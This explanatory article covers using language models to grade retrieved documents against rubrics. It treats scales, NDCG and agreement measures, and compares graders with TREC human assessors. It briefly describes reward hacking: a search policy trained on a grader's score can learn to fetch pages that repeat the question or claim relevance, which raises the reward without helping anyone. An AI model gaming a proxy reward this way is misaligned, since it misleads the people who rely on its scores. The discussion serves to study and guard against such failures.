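# Using a language model to grade retrieved documents against a rubric: reliability, calibration and reward hacking

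## What a document grader does and where its scores go

A document grader is a language model that scores search results. It takes a question, a document that a search system retrieved for that question, and a rubric that describes what each score means. It returns a score and often a short comment. Search engineers use the scores to compare systems and reorder results, and researchers have begun to use them as the reward when they train language models to search. Human assessors used to do this job by reading documents one at a time and marking how relevant each one was. Their grades are still the usual reference for checking a grader.

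The most common scale runs from 0 to 3. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, define the levels roughly like this:

- 0, non-relevant: the passage has nothing to do with the question.
- 1, related: the passage seems to be on the subject but holds no part of an answer.
- 2, highly relevant: the passage holds some or all of an answer, but unclearly or among a lot of other material.
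- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is devoted to the question and holds some or all of an answer.

These scores are ordinal. A 3 is better than a 2, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 0 to 1.

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) gives a typical case. The question is which foods are best for lowering cholesterol. The passage explains the two kinds of dietary fibre, lists foods that contain the soluble kind, and mentions that soluble fibre lowers cholesterol. The human assessor gave it a 2. Three of the four language models tested also gave it a 2. The smallest gave it a 3, which counts as overrating because the human grade is the reference. Farzi and Dietz add that one could argue for a grade above 2, so the human grade may itself be wrong.

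### How language models took over the job

Search researchers compare systems on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of questions (called topics), and human relevance grades for documents on each topic. The method dates from experiments at Cranfield around 1960 and is best known from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises every year. Teams run their systems on the same topics and submit ranked lists, called runs. Nobody can read a whole collection for every topic, so the organisers merge the top documents from all the runs into a pool and have assessors grade only the pool.

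*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the main task at TREC-8 in 1999, with 50 topics and 129 systems, produced more than 86,000 documents to judge. Judging them took over 700 assessor hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document.

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Faggioli and colleagues asked how much of the work of grading retrieved documents a language model could do. They described arrangements ranging from unaided human judgment, through machine assistance and human checking, to full automation. In their pilot of full automation, GPT-3.5 regraded the 10,828 judged passages of a 2021 TREC track for $111.90, or about a cent each, compared with 25 cents for a human judgment on a similar task. They noted in favour of using a model that it does not tire, works in many languages,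 and can write out a reason for each grade.

They raised more serious objections. Relevance means relevance to a person, and a model's grades might differ from people's in systematic ways that nobody can inspect. The company that owns the model can change it without notice. A search system built on the same model as its grader would get an inflated score. If human grades are the gold standard, comparing a model's grades with them cannot show that the model has become better than the humans. Most of the authors did not think full automation was the best route to credible research.

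*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reported that Microsoft had been using language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of Bing's offline metrics since late 2022. The model's labels cost about a twentieth as much as those of ordinary crowd workers. Microsoft used an in-house version of GPT-4 and released no software that others could run.

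Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Bing method on OpenAI's GPT-4o and published the code as an open toolkit, *UMBRELA* ("UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor"). Its prompt tells the model to consider the searcher's intent and the passage's trustworthiness before grading it. GPT-4o is not open, but Farzi and Dietz later ran the same prompt on models with public weights.

The organisers of TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from retrieved passages, used UMBRELA to grade passages. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs on 301 topics drawn from recent Bing logs. UMBRELA graded an average of 360 passages for each topic, or about 108,000 in total. The usable human results cover 86 topics, of which NIST's assessors graded 27 entirely by hand and 59 with some help from the model.

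### From grades to a system's score

To compare search systems, document grades are usually combined into a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards a system for putting good documents near the top. The formula in *RankSHAP* (2024), which goes back to work by Järvelin and Kekäläinen in 2002, divides each document's grade by log₂(rank + 1) and adds up the results to get the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing this by the DCG of the best possible order gives the NDCG, a number between 0 and 1.

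Suppose a topic has just four graded documents and a system returns them in an order that gives the grades 2, 3, 0, 1.

| Rank | Divisor, log₂(rank + 1) | Grade in the system's order | Contribution | Grade in the best order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3 | 1.89 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.00 |
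| Sum | | | 4.32 | | 4.76 |

The NDCG is 4.32 / 4.76, or 0.91. The system's score is the average NDCG over all topics. NDCG@10 means the sum stops at the tenth result.

*Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) uses a steeper formula, which replaces the grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, so a 3 is worth 7 points, a 2 is worth 3 and a 1 is worth 1. The same list then scores 0.84. Both versions are in common use, as *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) notes, so NDCG figures from two papers may not be comparable.

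If a grader overrates the third document, giving it a 2 where the assessor gave a 0, the score under the first formula rises from 0.91 to 0.94. The rise is small partly because the extra grade also raises the best possible sum. If the grader makes the same kind of mistake for every system, the order of the systems may not change.

Whether the order survives is what Kendall's tau measures. Take every pair of systems and check whether the human grades and the model's grades put the two in the same order:

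tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The 77 runs of 2024 make 2,926 pairs, so if there are no ties, a tau of 0.90 would mean that the two rankings order about 146 of them differently. Faggioli and colleagues cite 0.90 from an earlier experiment that compared two sets of human judgments, so it is a reasonable standard for a grader that is as good as another person.

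Cohen's kappa looks at single labels. It measures how often two graders give the same document the same grade, after allowing for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Correcting for chance matters because most documents in a pool are irrelevant. If an assessor and a model each mark 20 documents in 100 as relevant, they would agree on 68 by chance alone. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is only 0.5. Faggioli and colleagues quote a similar benchmark, 0.52, for agreement between two groups of trained people.

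A grader can score high on one measure and low on the other. On data from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, Farzi and Dietz found that a small model, FLAN-T5-large, reached a tau of 0.87 with a kappa of 0.06. It matched people's exact grades barely more often than chance would, yet it ranked the systems much as people did. This can happen because a system's score averages grades over many documents and topics, so scattered errors largely cancel. Errors in a single document's grade don't cancel this way, so a high tau is little evidence that any particular grade is right.

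### Measuring, selecting, rewarding

A grader's errors do the least harm when its scores are used to compare finished systems. The systems have already produced their lists of documents, so the scores can't influence what the lists contain. Errors matter to the extent that they favour one system over another.

Selecting or re-ranking documents requires a more accurate grader, because picking the highest scores also picks the documents that were mistakenly scored too high. Suppose five of 100 candidate documents deserve the top score of 3. A grader gives a 3 to those five and to five others, and scores the rest correctly. It is right on 95 of the 100 documents, but half of its top ten don't belong there.

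The score is under the most pressure when it is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes search agents whose policy chooses, among other things, when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results. Nobody shows the policy which queries are good, so it has to learn this from the reward alone.

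A document grader's score, when used as the reward, is a proxy reward. It stands in for what people want, which is documents that help answer the question. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without making the documents more helpful, or while making them less helpful. This can happen without the policy intending to cheat. Suppose a grader gives a 3 to any page whose headline repeats the question. Queries that retrieve such pages will get higher rewards, so training will make those queries more frequent, and the average reward will rise whether or not the pages answer the question.

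Training on a model's labels can work well. Thomas and colleagues retrained parts of Bing's ranker on them and got about six months' worth of relevance improvement in one step. They also warned that optimising towards such labels risks fitting the model's quirks instead of improving relevance. They had not yet seen this in their data, but thought it might happen once language models played a larger part in ranking or web authors began to write for the grader.

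A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy makes several attempts at the same question, the grader scores each one, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 1.5, the standard deviation is 1.12, and the best attempt gets an advantage of 1.34. With rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 3, the best attempt gets 1.73, although it beat the others by only one grade. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when rewards barely differ, dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the advantage. If the rewards are all equal, the divisor is zero, so the version in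 *OR Else* (2026) sets a minimum. A grader that marks every attempt one grade too low does no harm here, because the mean drops by the same amount, but one wrong grade among the four attempts can determine what the policy learns from that question.

*DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that current training methods rely completely on the reward, even though no one can ensure that it is always right. It reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps.

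### Four properties of a grader

"Is the grader any good?" turns out to be several questions, and a good answer to one says little about the rest.

Validity means that the scores follow the quality people care about, so better documents get higher grades. Thomas and colleagues treat it as the main criterion and check it against "gold" labels, ideally from the person who had the question. A grader can be valid but poorly calibrated, unreliable and easy to game. For example, it may usually score the better page above the worse one, but mark pages a grade too low, vary by a grade between runs, and give a 3 to any page that opens by promising a complete answer.

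Run-to-run consistency means that a grader gives the same input the same score each time. Bing's engineers check for this by relabelling a fixed set of queries, whose labels they expect to stay the same from day to day. In one experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite, human assessors who saw a document for a second time agreed with their own first label only 52% of the time. Consistency alone doesn't make a grader good. A grader that gave a 3 to every page from one encyclopedia and a 0 to everything else would be perfectly consistent, but its scores wouldn't depend on the question, its mix of grades would look nothing like an assessor's, and a policy could get high scores by adding the encyclopedia's name to every query.

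Calibration means that scores or probabilities match how often human assessors assign each grade. Re-ranking one list doesn't require it, since only the order of the documents matters, but a rule such as "keep everything above 2" does, because a 2 has to mean the same thing for every question. On the topics that NIST's assessors graded by hand in 2024, about 8% of passages got a 3. A grader could match that share, and the shares of the other grades, by drawing grades at random, with high grades more likely for longer pages. It would be calibrated overall, but its grades would change on every run, be unrelated to the question, and go up whenever a policy fetched longer pages.

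A grader resists optimisation if a rise in its score still reflects a rise in quality after selection or training has optimised for that score. At a minimum, a policy must not be able to raise the score without improving quality. A grader that chooses between 0 and 3 by coin toss meets this minimum, because no query changes the odds, but it is useless because its scores are not valid, consistent or calibrated. Resistance is the hardest of the four properties to check in advance. Validity, consistency and calibration can be estimated on a fixed set of documents, but a set collected before training may contain few of the pages that a trained policy will learn to find.

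## Writing the rubric and choosing the scale

Definitions such as "related" and "highly relevant" leave many pages open to dispute, and a good rubric settles the likely disputes in advance. Take the question "How long can cooked rice be kept in a fridge?" and suppose that a search system finds four pages:

- The storage guide: "Put leftover rice in a sealed container and refrigerate it within an hour. Eat it within three to four days."
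- The recipe: "Simmer the rice for 12 minutes, then drain it. Any leftovers can go in the fridge."
- The echo page: "How long can cooked rice be kept in a fridge? Many people wonder how long cooked rice can be kept in a fridge. Read on to find out!"
- The raw-rice page: "Uncooked brown rice keeps for up to a year in the fridge."

A rubric for this question might look like this:

- 3: The page states how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge and is mainly about storing it.
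- 2: The page states how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge, but vaguely or among a lot of other material.
- 1: The page has some information about rice, but no storage time for cooked rice in a fridge.
- 0: The page has no information about rice, even if it repeats the question's words.

The storage guide gets a 3, the recipe and the raw-rice page get a 1, and the echo page gets a 0.

Two of these grades are debatable. The standard definitions would give the echo page a 1, since it is on the subject. The rubric above is harsher because language models tend to overrate such pages. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites experiments in which adding the query's words to a passage, or even a statement that the passage is relevant, could lead a model to label it relevant. The raw-rice page might deserve a 0, because a reader who overlooks "uncooked"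 could eat very old leftovers. Either grade is defensible in both cases, but the rubric has to state which one to give, or the grader may score similar pages differently.

Writing a separate rubric by hand is slow for several hundred topics and infeasible for all the questions used to train a search agent. Most methods therefore use one general rubric for all questions, though a few have a language model write one for each question.

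### One overall grade

UMBRELA, the open version of Bing's grader, uses a single prompt. Its parts come in this order:

1. Definitions of the grades 0 to 3.
2. An extra instruction about borderline cases.
3. The question and the passage.
4. Steps for the model to follow: consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent (M), measure how trustworthy the passage is (T), then weigh these and decide on a final score (O).
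5. An output format, which allows only the final score and no reasoning.

The storage guide would score well on M. Its T score would depend on whether it looks like a reliable source on food safety. The prompt doesn't specify how much T counts, so a correct answer on a dubious-looking site could get a 3 or a 2.

The instruction about borderline cases is weak because it reserves the top grade for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic", without requiring the passage to answer the question. The echo page fits that description, although it would get a 1 under the definitions a few lines earlier. Anyone adapting the prompt should rewrite the instruction to depend on whether the passage answers the question.

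Smaller models also have trouble with the output format. Farzi and Dietz found that Llama 3 8B often didn't follow it, and that 1.6% to 1.9% of its outputs contained no usable score. Their code recorded these as 0, which makes a formatting failure look the same as an irrelevant page. Recording them as missing would be safer.

A grader that returns a comment needs a different format. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that JPMorganChase used to choose a search system for financial news. It writes an explanation of at most two lines, then a score from 0 to 2. Putting the explanation first encourages the model to reason before it scores, and people can use the explanation to look into errors afterwards.

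### Breaking the grade into parts

A single number doesn't show why a page got it. Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Best in Tau@LLMJudge*, split relevance into four criteria, each with its own prompt and its own 0 to 3 grade:

- Exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query.
- Coverage: how much of the passage discusses the query and related topics.
- Topicality: whether the passage is about the whole query and not just one word of it.
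- Contextual fit: whether the passage gives relevant background.

A fifth prompt then shows the model the query, the passage and the four grades, and asks for an overall grade. In a simpler variant, code adds up the four grades and converts the sum: 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0. Plausible grades for the rice pages would be:

| Page | Exactness | Coverage | Topicality | Contextual fit | Sum | Grade |
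|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage guide | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Recipe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Echo page | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Raw-rice page | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The echo page now scores higher than the recipe, and with one more point it would get a 2. Only exactness requires an answer, so a page with no answer can score 9 of the 12 points. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) tuned the cut-offs on development data to match human judgments as closely as possible, so they may not suit another collection.

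The case for separate prompts is that each call is a simpler task, which should help small models most, and a person can check each grade. For example, if the raw-rice page got a 3 for exactness, the mistake would be easy to spot.

In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) derive the rubric from examples. They take query-document pairs graded by people, with equal numbers at each grade, and have OpenAI's reasoning model o1 explain the grades. The model then turns its explanations into rules for each grade, under five headings: intent alignment, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. After three rounds they freeze the rubric and give it to a different model, which grades new documents. This method builds the human graders' habits into the rubric, including any bad ones.

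The RUBRIC method replaces criteria with test questions (Farzi and Dietz, 2024, *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*). GPT-3.5 writes ten short questions for each query, and a second model grades from 0 to 5 how well a passage answers each one. The passage's label is its highest grade on any question. People are supposed to edit the questions, which Farzi and Dietz think comes more naturally than grading passages, but they left a study with human editors for later.

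Taking the best grade can give a passage that answers a related question a higher label than one that answers the query, as their own example shows. The query is "When did rock'n'roll begin?", and one of the ten questions is about pioneers of the genre. A dictionary entry that mentions Elvis Presley gets a 5 on that question, so its label is 5. A passage that dates the start of the rock and roll era to around 1950 gets only a 4. For the rice query, a page about the smell of spoiled rice could get full marks in the same way. The software can instead require a good grade on several questions, but for a narrow query, requiring an answer to the query itself would make more sense.

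Finally, a rubric can consist of yes/no criteria with weights, including negative weights for faults:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the document meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

For the rice question, the criteria might be:

- +5: states how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge
- +2: explains how to store it safely
- +1: names a source
- −4: gives a storage time for something else that a reader could mistake for the answer

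The positive weights add up to 8. The storage guide meets the +5 and +2 criteria, so it scores 7/8, or 0.88. The raw-rice page meets only the −4 criterion, so it scores −4/8, or −0.5. Raising negative scores to 0 would give it the same score as the recipe and the echo page, hiding the fact that it is worse than useless.

The weights need some care. A page with storage tips and a source but no storage time would score 3/8, and a policy in training may learn to collect those easy points. One fix is to give 0 to any page that fails the +5 criterion for storage time.

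### Agreement on labels and on system order

The choice of method depends on whether the grades must be right for each document or only put search systems in the right order. In LLMJudge, a 2024 challenge on passages from TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, the four-prompts method had the best tau, which measures agreement on the order of systems, but did much less well on kappa, which measures agreement on labels. The table compares its results with Farzi and Dietz's figures for UMBRELA on data from the same challenge, though the two sets of passages may not match exactly.

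| Method and model | Tau (system order) | Kappa (four-level labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Four prompts, Llama 3 8B | 0.948 | 0.18 |
| Four prompts with summed grades, Llama 3 8B | 0.930 | 0.21 |
| UMBRELA, Llama 3 8B | 0.931 | 0.19 |
| UMBRELA, GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.31 |

With the same small model, using four prompts gives nearly the same results as using one. The 35 systems form 595 pairs, so the gap between a tau of 0.948 and one of 0.931 is about five pairs. Switching to GPT-4o raises kappa far more than any change of method does, but lowers tau slightly. For training data or rewards, where each label matters, using a better model looks more worthwhile than adding criteria.

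*TRUE* is less predictable. With Llama 3 8B, Dewan and colleagues got a tau of 0.92 on the 2019 Deep Learning data, ahead of UMBRELA's 0.89. On the 2023 data they got only 0.56, while UMBRELA got 0.93. When they had the model reason through the five headings before grading, their tau on the 2023 data rose only to 0.70. For agreement on labels, they report kappas of 0.20 to 0.25.

Test questions seem to help most with broad topics. With the small model FLAN-T5-large, Farzi and Dietz's RUBRIC got a tau of 0.875 on the short questions of the 2020 Deep Learning track, and the best direct prompt got 0.880. On a collection of broad textbook topics, RUBRIC got between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the cut-off for relevance, and no direct prompt got above 0.58. A topic like the structure of the skin has many parts that a model can check one by one, while the rice question has only one. It isn't clear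 how much of this advantage would remain with a stronger model.

Two models can grade many documents differently and still rank search systems in a similar order. Nelson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same 18,870 documents about COVID-19 with the same rubric. The models disagreed on 27% of the documents, but their rankings of 11 search systems had a correlation of 0.89.

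#### Grades or preferences

All the methods so far are pointwise, meaning that the model grades one document at a time. The alternative is to show it two documents and ask which is more relevant. Arabzadeh and Clarke compared the two approaches using GPT-4o. To guard against a bias towards whichever document comes first, they asked about each pair in both orders and called it a tie if the answers conflicted. A document's score was the number of comparisons it won.

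The test on documents used pairs that people had graded differently. When one document was the best available and the other was irrelevant, judging by preferences identified the better one 91% of the time, compared with 79% for UMBRELA. Part of this gap comes from ties, which don't count as agreement and are much more common with a four-level scale than with a count of wins. With only two levels, relevant and not relevant, the model gave both documents the same grade in 77% of pairs that compared a best document with an acceptable one.

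On the order of systems, preferences lost their lead. These are the taus against the official human ranking:

| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not relevant | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| UMBRELA, 0 to 3 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Test questions, best grade | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| Weighted facts | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.760 |
| Preferences | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

The weighted facts are short statements that a model extracted from relevant documents. Vital facts have a weight of 1 and lesser ones 0.5, and there are no penalties. The comparison used a measure of system quality that needs only the order of documents. Even the human grades reached no more than 0.953, 0.956 and 0.916 on this measure, so the simple yes/no grader was close to that limit in 2021.

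Preferences may do worse here because they never record that a page is irrelevant. If a search returned only the recipe and the echo page, one of them would probably win and get a positive score, though neither answers the question. Preferences also require more model calls. Comparing every pair among 100 documents takes 4,950 comparisons. Arabzadeh and Clarke sampled fewer than seven comparisons per document, but running each one in both orders could still take close to 1,400 calls for 100 documents, against 100 for pointwise grades.

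Preferences work well for picking the best of a few candidates for one question. Pointwise grades are better when scores must mean the same thing across questions, or when new documents keep arriving and the old grades should remain valid.

### How many levels

*Beyond Yes and No* found that language models rank documents better when the prompt offers several levels of relevance instead of two. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, repeated the comparison with the open model FLAN-UL2, which re-ranked the top 100 results of a keyword search on eight collections. The average NDCG@10 was 0.436 with two levels, 0.474 with three, 0.480 with four and 0.485 with a numerical scale from 0 to 4. In the original study, a different model did worse with a scale of 0 to 10 (0.475) than with 0 to 4 (0.502).

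These figures measure how well the model ranks documents, not label agreement or how well it ranks retrieval systems. About half of the gain from using three levels instead of two came from one collection of scientific claims. The scores were also averages of the levels, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, a technique related to calibration. When FLAN-UL2 had to write out a level, it chose the lowest for 4,793 of 5,000 pairs on one collection, so offering it more levels could help little.

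Newer models gain less from extra levels. Zhuang and colleagues also tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Going from two levels to three raised the average by about 0.006 for two of them and lowered it by 0.008 for Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. The loss for Jev depended on how the researchers broke ties.

Three or four levels is a sensible default, but there is little evidence that four work better than three. It is more useful to ask whether you would treat a 2 differently from a 3. The top two grades of the rice rubric could be merged if a search agent only needs a page that gives the storage time, but they should stay separate if it has to choose between a clear page and a rambling one.

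### Long rubrics

Adding a criterion for every fault that turns up can change how a model judges the other criteria. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton (2026) found that models judge a rule differently when it sits in a long list. They simplified OpenAI's specification for its models' behaviour into 57 rules and had six models judge whether 500 conversations broke them, both with all the rules in one prompt and with each rule in a separate prompt.

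Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, and the model almost always found fewer violations when it saw the whole list. In one conversation that Liao and colleagues describe, a parent asks about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and an AI answers that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violations when it saw the full list.

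The verdicts on individual rules had changed, but the models were still combining them correctly. When the models had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched those individual verdicts.

Liao and colleagues also report that conflicts between the overall verdict and the separate verdicts on each rule became more common as the list grew, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with 57. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a single violation counts as breaking the whole set, so false alarms in the separate checks accumulate. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 57 checks would produce at least one in 68% of conversations. The comparison of single rules doesn't have this problem, but it still doesn't establish which verdict was correct, since there were no reference answers and a model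 that sees one rule alone may be too strict.

The study looked at AI responses, not retrieved documents. If the effect carries over, a grader with a long list would miss penalties, such as the −4 for the raw-rice page, and score bad pages too high. The effect on positive criteria is harder to guess because the missed violations could have two explanations. A grader that had become more lenient would credit more positive criteria, but one that overlooked items on the list would credit fewer.

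Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced the conflicts for three of the six models and increased them for two. Training worked better, cutting the conflict rate for one model from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exemptions also helped. Two such versions removed the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced one in 4%.

A document rubric should therefore have a short list of criteria and state which ones override others. Any criterion that the grader must not miss should get its own call. Liao and colleagues cite another study in which separate calls gave better results on rubric criteria. With a separate call for each criterion, grading ten documents on eight criteria takes 80 calls instead of ten. An alternative that takes fewer calls is to grade a small sample both ways and separate only the criteria whose verdicts change.

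### How much the wording matters

In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people with experience in search research and 15 language models to write grading prompts from the same guidelines. They discarded the unusable prompts, which left 24 each for yes/no labels, 0 to 3 grades and preferences, and tested the rest on three models.

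With GPT-4o, the prompts for 0 to 3 grades all did about equally well, with an average kappa of 0.215 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. The yes/no prompts written by people averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, which suggests that some of them failed almost completely. The yes/no prompts written by language models averaged 0.43 and varied much less. Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that 0 to 3 grades are the most sensitive to wording, but most of the variances they report suggest the opposite. With the two smaller models, nearly every prompt for 0 to 3 grades produced such low agreement that a small variance doesn't indicate reliability.

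UMBRELA was among the best prompts on all three models. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect it did well because it breaks relevance into aspects such as intent and trustworthiness. Farzi and Dietz tested a similar idea by running Llama 3 8B with a simpler prompt that leaves those aspects out. Kappa on the four-level labels changed by at most 0.014 on each of three data sets. Tau for the ranking of systems fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on the 2019 data, rose from 0.87 to 0.90 on the 2020 data and stayed the same on the 2023 data. They describe the effect of wording as small, which is fair for the labels but understates the change in the 2019 ranking.

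Rewording the question can also shift the scores while leaving the order of documents almost unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues gave Jev either the TREC assessors' four-level question or a plain two-level one. The chance that it scored a random relevant passage above a random irrelevant one was 0.861 with the four-level question and 0.855 with the two-level one, but its raw probabilities were much further from the human labels with the two-level question. A team that rewords its prompt may therefore have to reset every cut-off that depends on the scores, even if its rankings don't change.

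## Checking the grades against human assessors

To check whether a grader applies its rubric correctly, people have to grade some of the same documents. Random sampling wastes effort because most documents in a pool are irrelevant. If the grader gave 5% of the pool a grade of 3, a random sample of 100 documents would include only about five of them. Sampling 50 documents from each of the grader's four grades gives a much better estimate of how reliable each grade is.

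The assessors should follow the same rubric as the grader, but they shouldn't see its grades. In the TREC 2024 comparison, Upadhyay and colleagues had two groups of NIST assessors grade only passages that UMBRELA had not marked 0. One group saw UMBRELA's grades and the other didn't. The average per-topic tau between human and model grades was 0.72 for the first group and 0.62 for the second. The groups had different topics, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that the first group anchored on the grades it saw.

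Suppose an assessor and a grader have both graded the same 100 documents, drawn at random to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Grader gave 0 | Grader gave 1 | Grader gave 2 | Grader gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor gave 0 | 30 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| Assessor gave 1 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Assessor gave 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| Assessor gave 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 31 | 19 | 16 | 100 |

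Four figures follow from the table:

- Overrating: the cells above the diagonal add up to 33, so the grader overrated 33% of the documents.
- Underrating: the cells below the diagonal add up to 10, or 10%.
- Mean bias: the overrated documents are 39 grade levels too high in total and the underrated ones 12 too low. The average error is (39 − 12) / 100, or +0.27 of a grade.
- Kappa: the two agree on 57 documents. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.34 + 0.20 × 0.31 + 0.20 × 0.19 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.286, so kappa is (0.57 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.286), or 0.40.

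Merging grades 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 to make yes/no labels raises agreement to 85% and kappa to 0.66, even though the original grades are the same. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of grade levels.

The columns show that the assessor agreed with 30 of the grader's 34 zeros but only 7 of its 16 threes. If a search agent kept only the documents the grader gave a 3, the assessor would have graded more than half of them lower.

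If the sample has equal numbers from each grade, the overall figures need reweighting by each grade's share of the pool. Suppose the grader overrated half of its 1s, 40% of its 2s and half of its 3s. It can't overrate a document by giving it a 0, so the unweighted average across the four grades is 35%. If 60% of the pool got a 0, 25% a 1, 10% a 2 and 5% a 3, the correct figure is 19%.

### The TREC 2024 comparison

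The 2024 topics were new, so the models could not have learned the human grades in training. The 27 topics that assessors graded entirely by hand had an average of 332 passages each. Of these, the assessors gave a 0 to an average of 172, and UMBRELA to only 108. UMBRELA gave more 1s, 2s and 3s than the assessors did. In all, UMBRELA gave a 3 to 384 passages that the assessors gave a 2, while both gave a 3 to only 263.

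Some of UMBRELA's generous grades came from inferences that the assessors didn't accept. For a question about how Marius changed the Roman empire, it gave a 3 to a page of clues that describe him without naming him, and the assessor gave the page a 0. The assessors made mistakes too. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave a 3 to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and UMBRELA gave it a 0.

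Despite these differences, the 77 runs ranked in nearly the same order under both sets of grades. Tau was 0.89 for NDCG@20 and 0.94 for NDCG@100. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace manual ones for comparing runs in evaluations like TREC. When the runs were ranked on each topic separately, tau for NDCG@20 averaged only 0.55.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the data and rejected that conclusion. Among the 60 best systems by human grades, tau was about 0.85. Among the best 20 it fell to 0.51, which means the two sets of grades disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs of systems. The system that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth under human grades, and the system that humans ranked first came sixth under UMBRELA. Another run fell from fifth under UMBRELA to 28th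 under human grades, but its makers had designed it to exploit this kind of grader.

Poor systems raise the overall tau because almost any grader can tell them from good ones. If a grader always ranks five good systems above five poor ones but orders each group at random, it correctly orders all 25 pairs of a good and a poor system and about half of the other 20 pairs. Its tau is (35 − 10) / 45, or 0.56, even though it can't tell any two good systems apart. Researchers therefore can't use it to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

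Having only 27 topics limits what either side can conclude. When Upadhyay and colleagues recalculated tau for NDCG@20 on random subsets of the topics, it averaged 0.81 with 18 topics and 0.77 with nine. With more than 27, scattered errors would cancel more fully, so agreement among the top 20 might also rise, though this is a guess. Neither the 0.89 nor the 0.51 comes with a margin of error.

The human ranking of the top systems is uncertain too. If the gap between two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across topics, its average over 27 topics has a standard error of about 0.04, so human grades couldn't reliably separate two systems that are 0.03 apart. The organisers lacked the time and money to collect a second set of human grades, which would have shown how often two people disagree about the top 20. So nobody knows whether a second assessor would have done better than 0.51.

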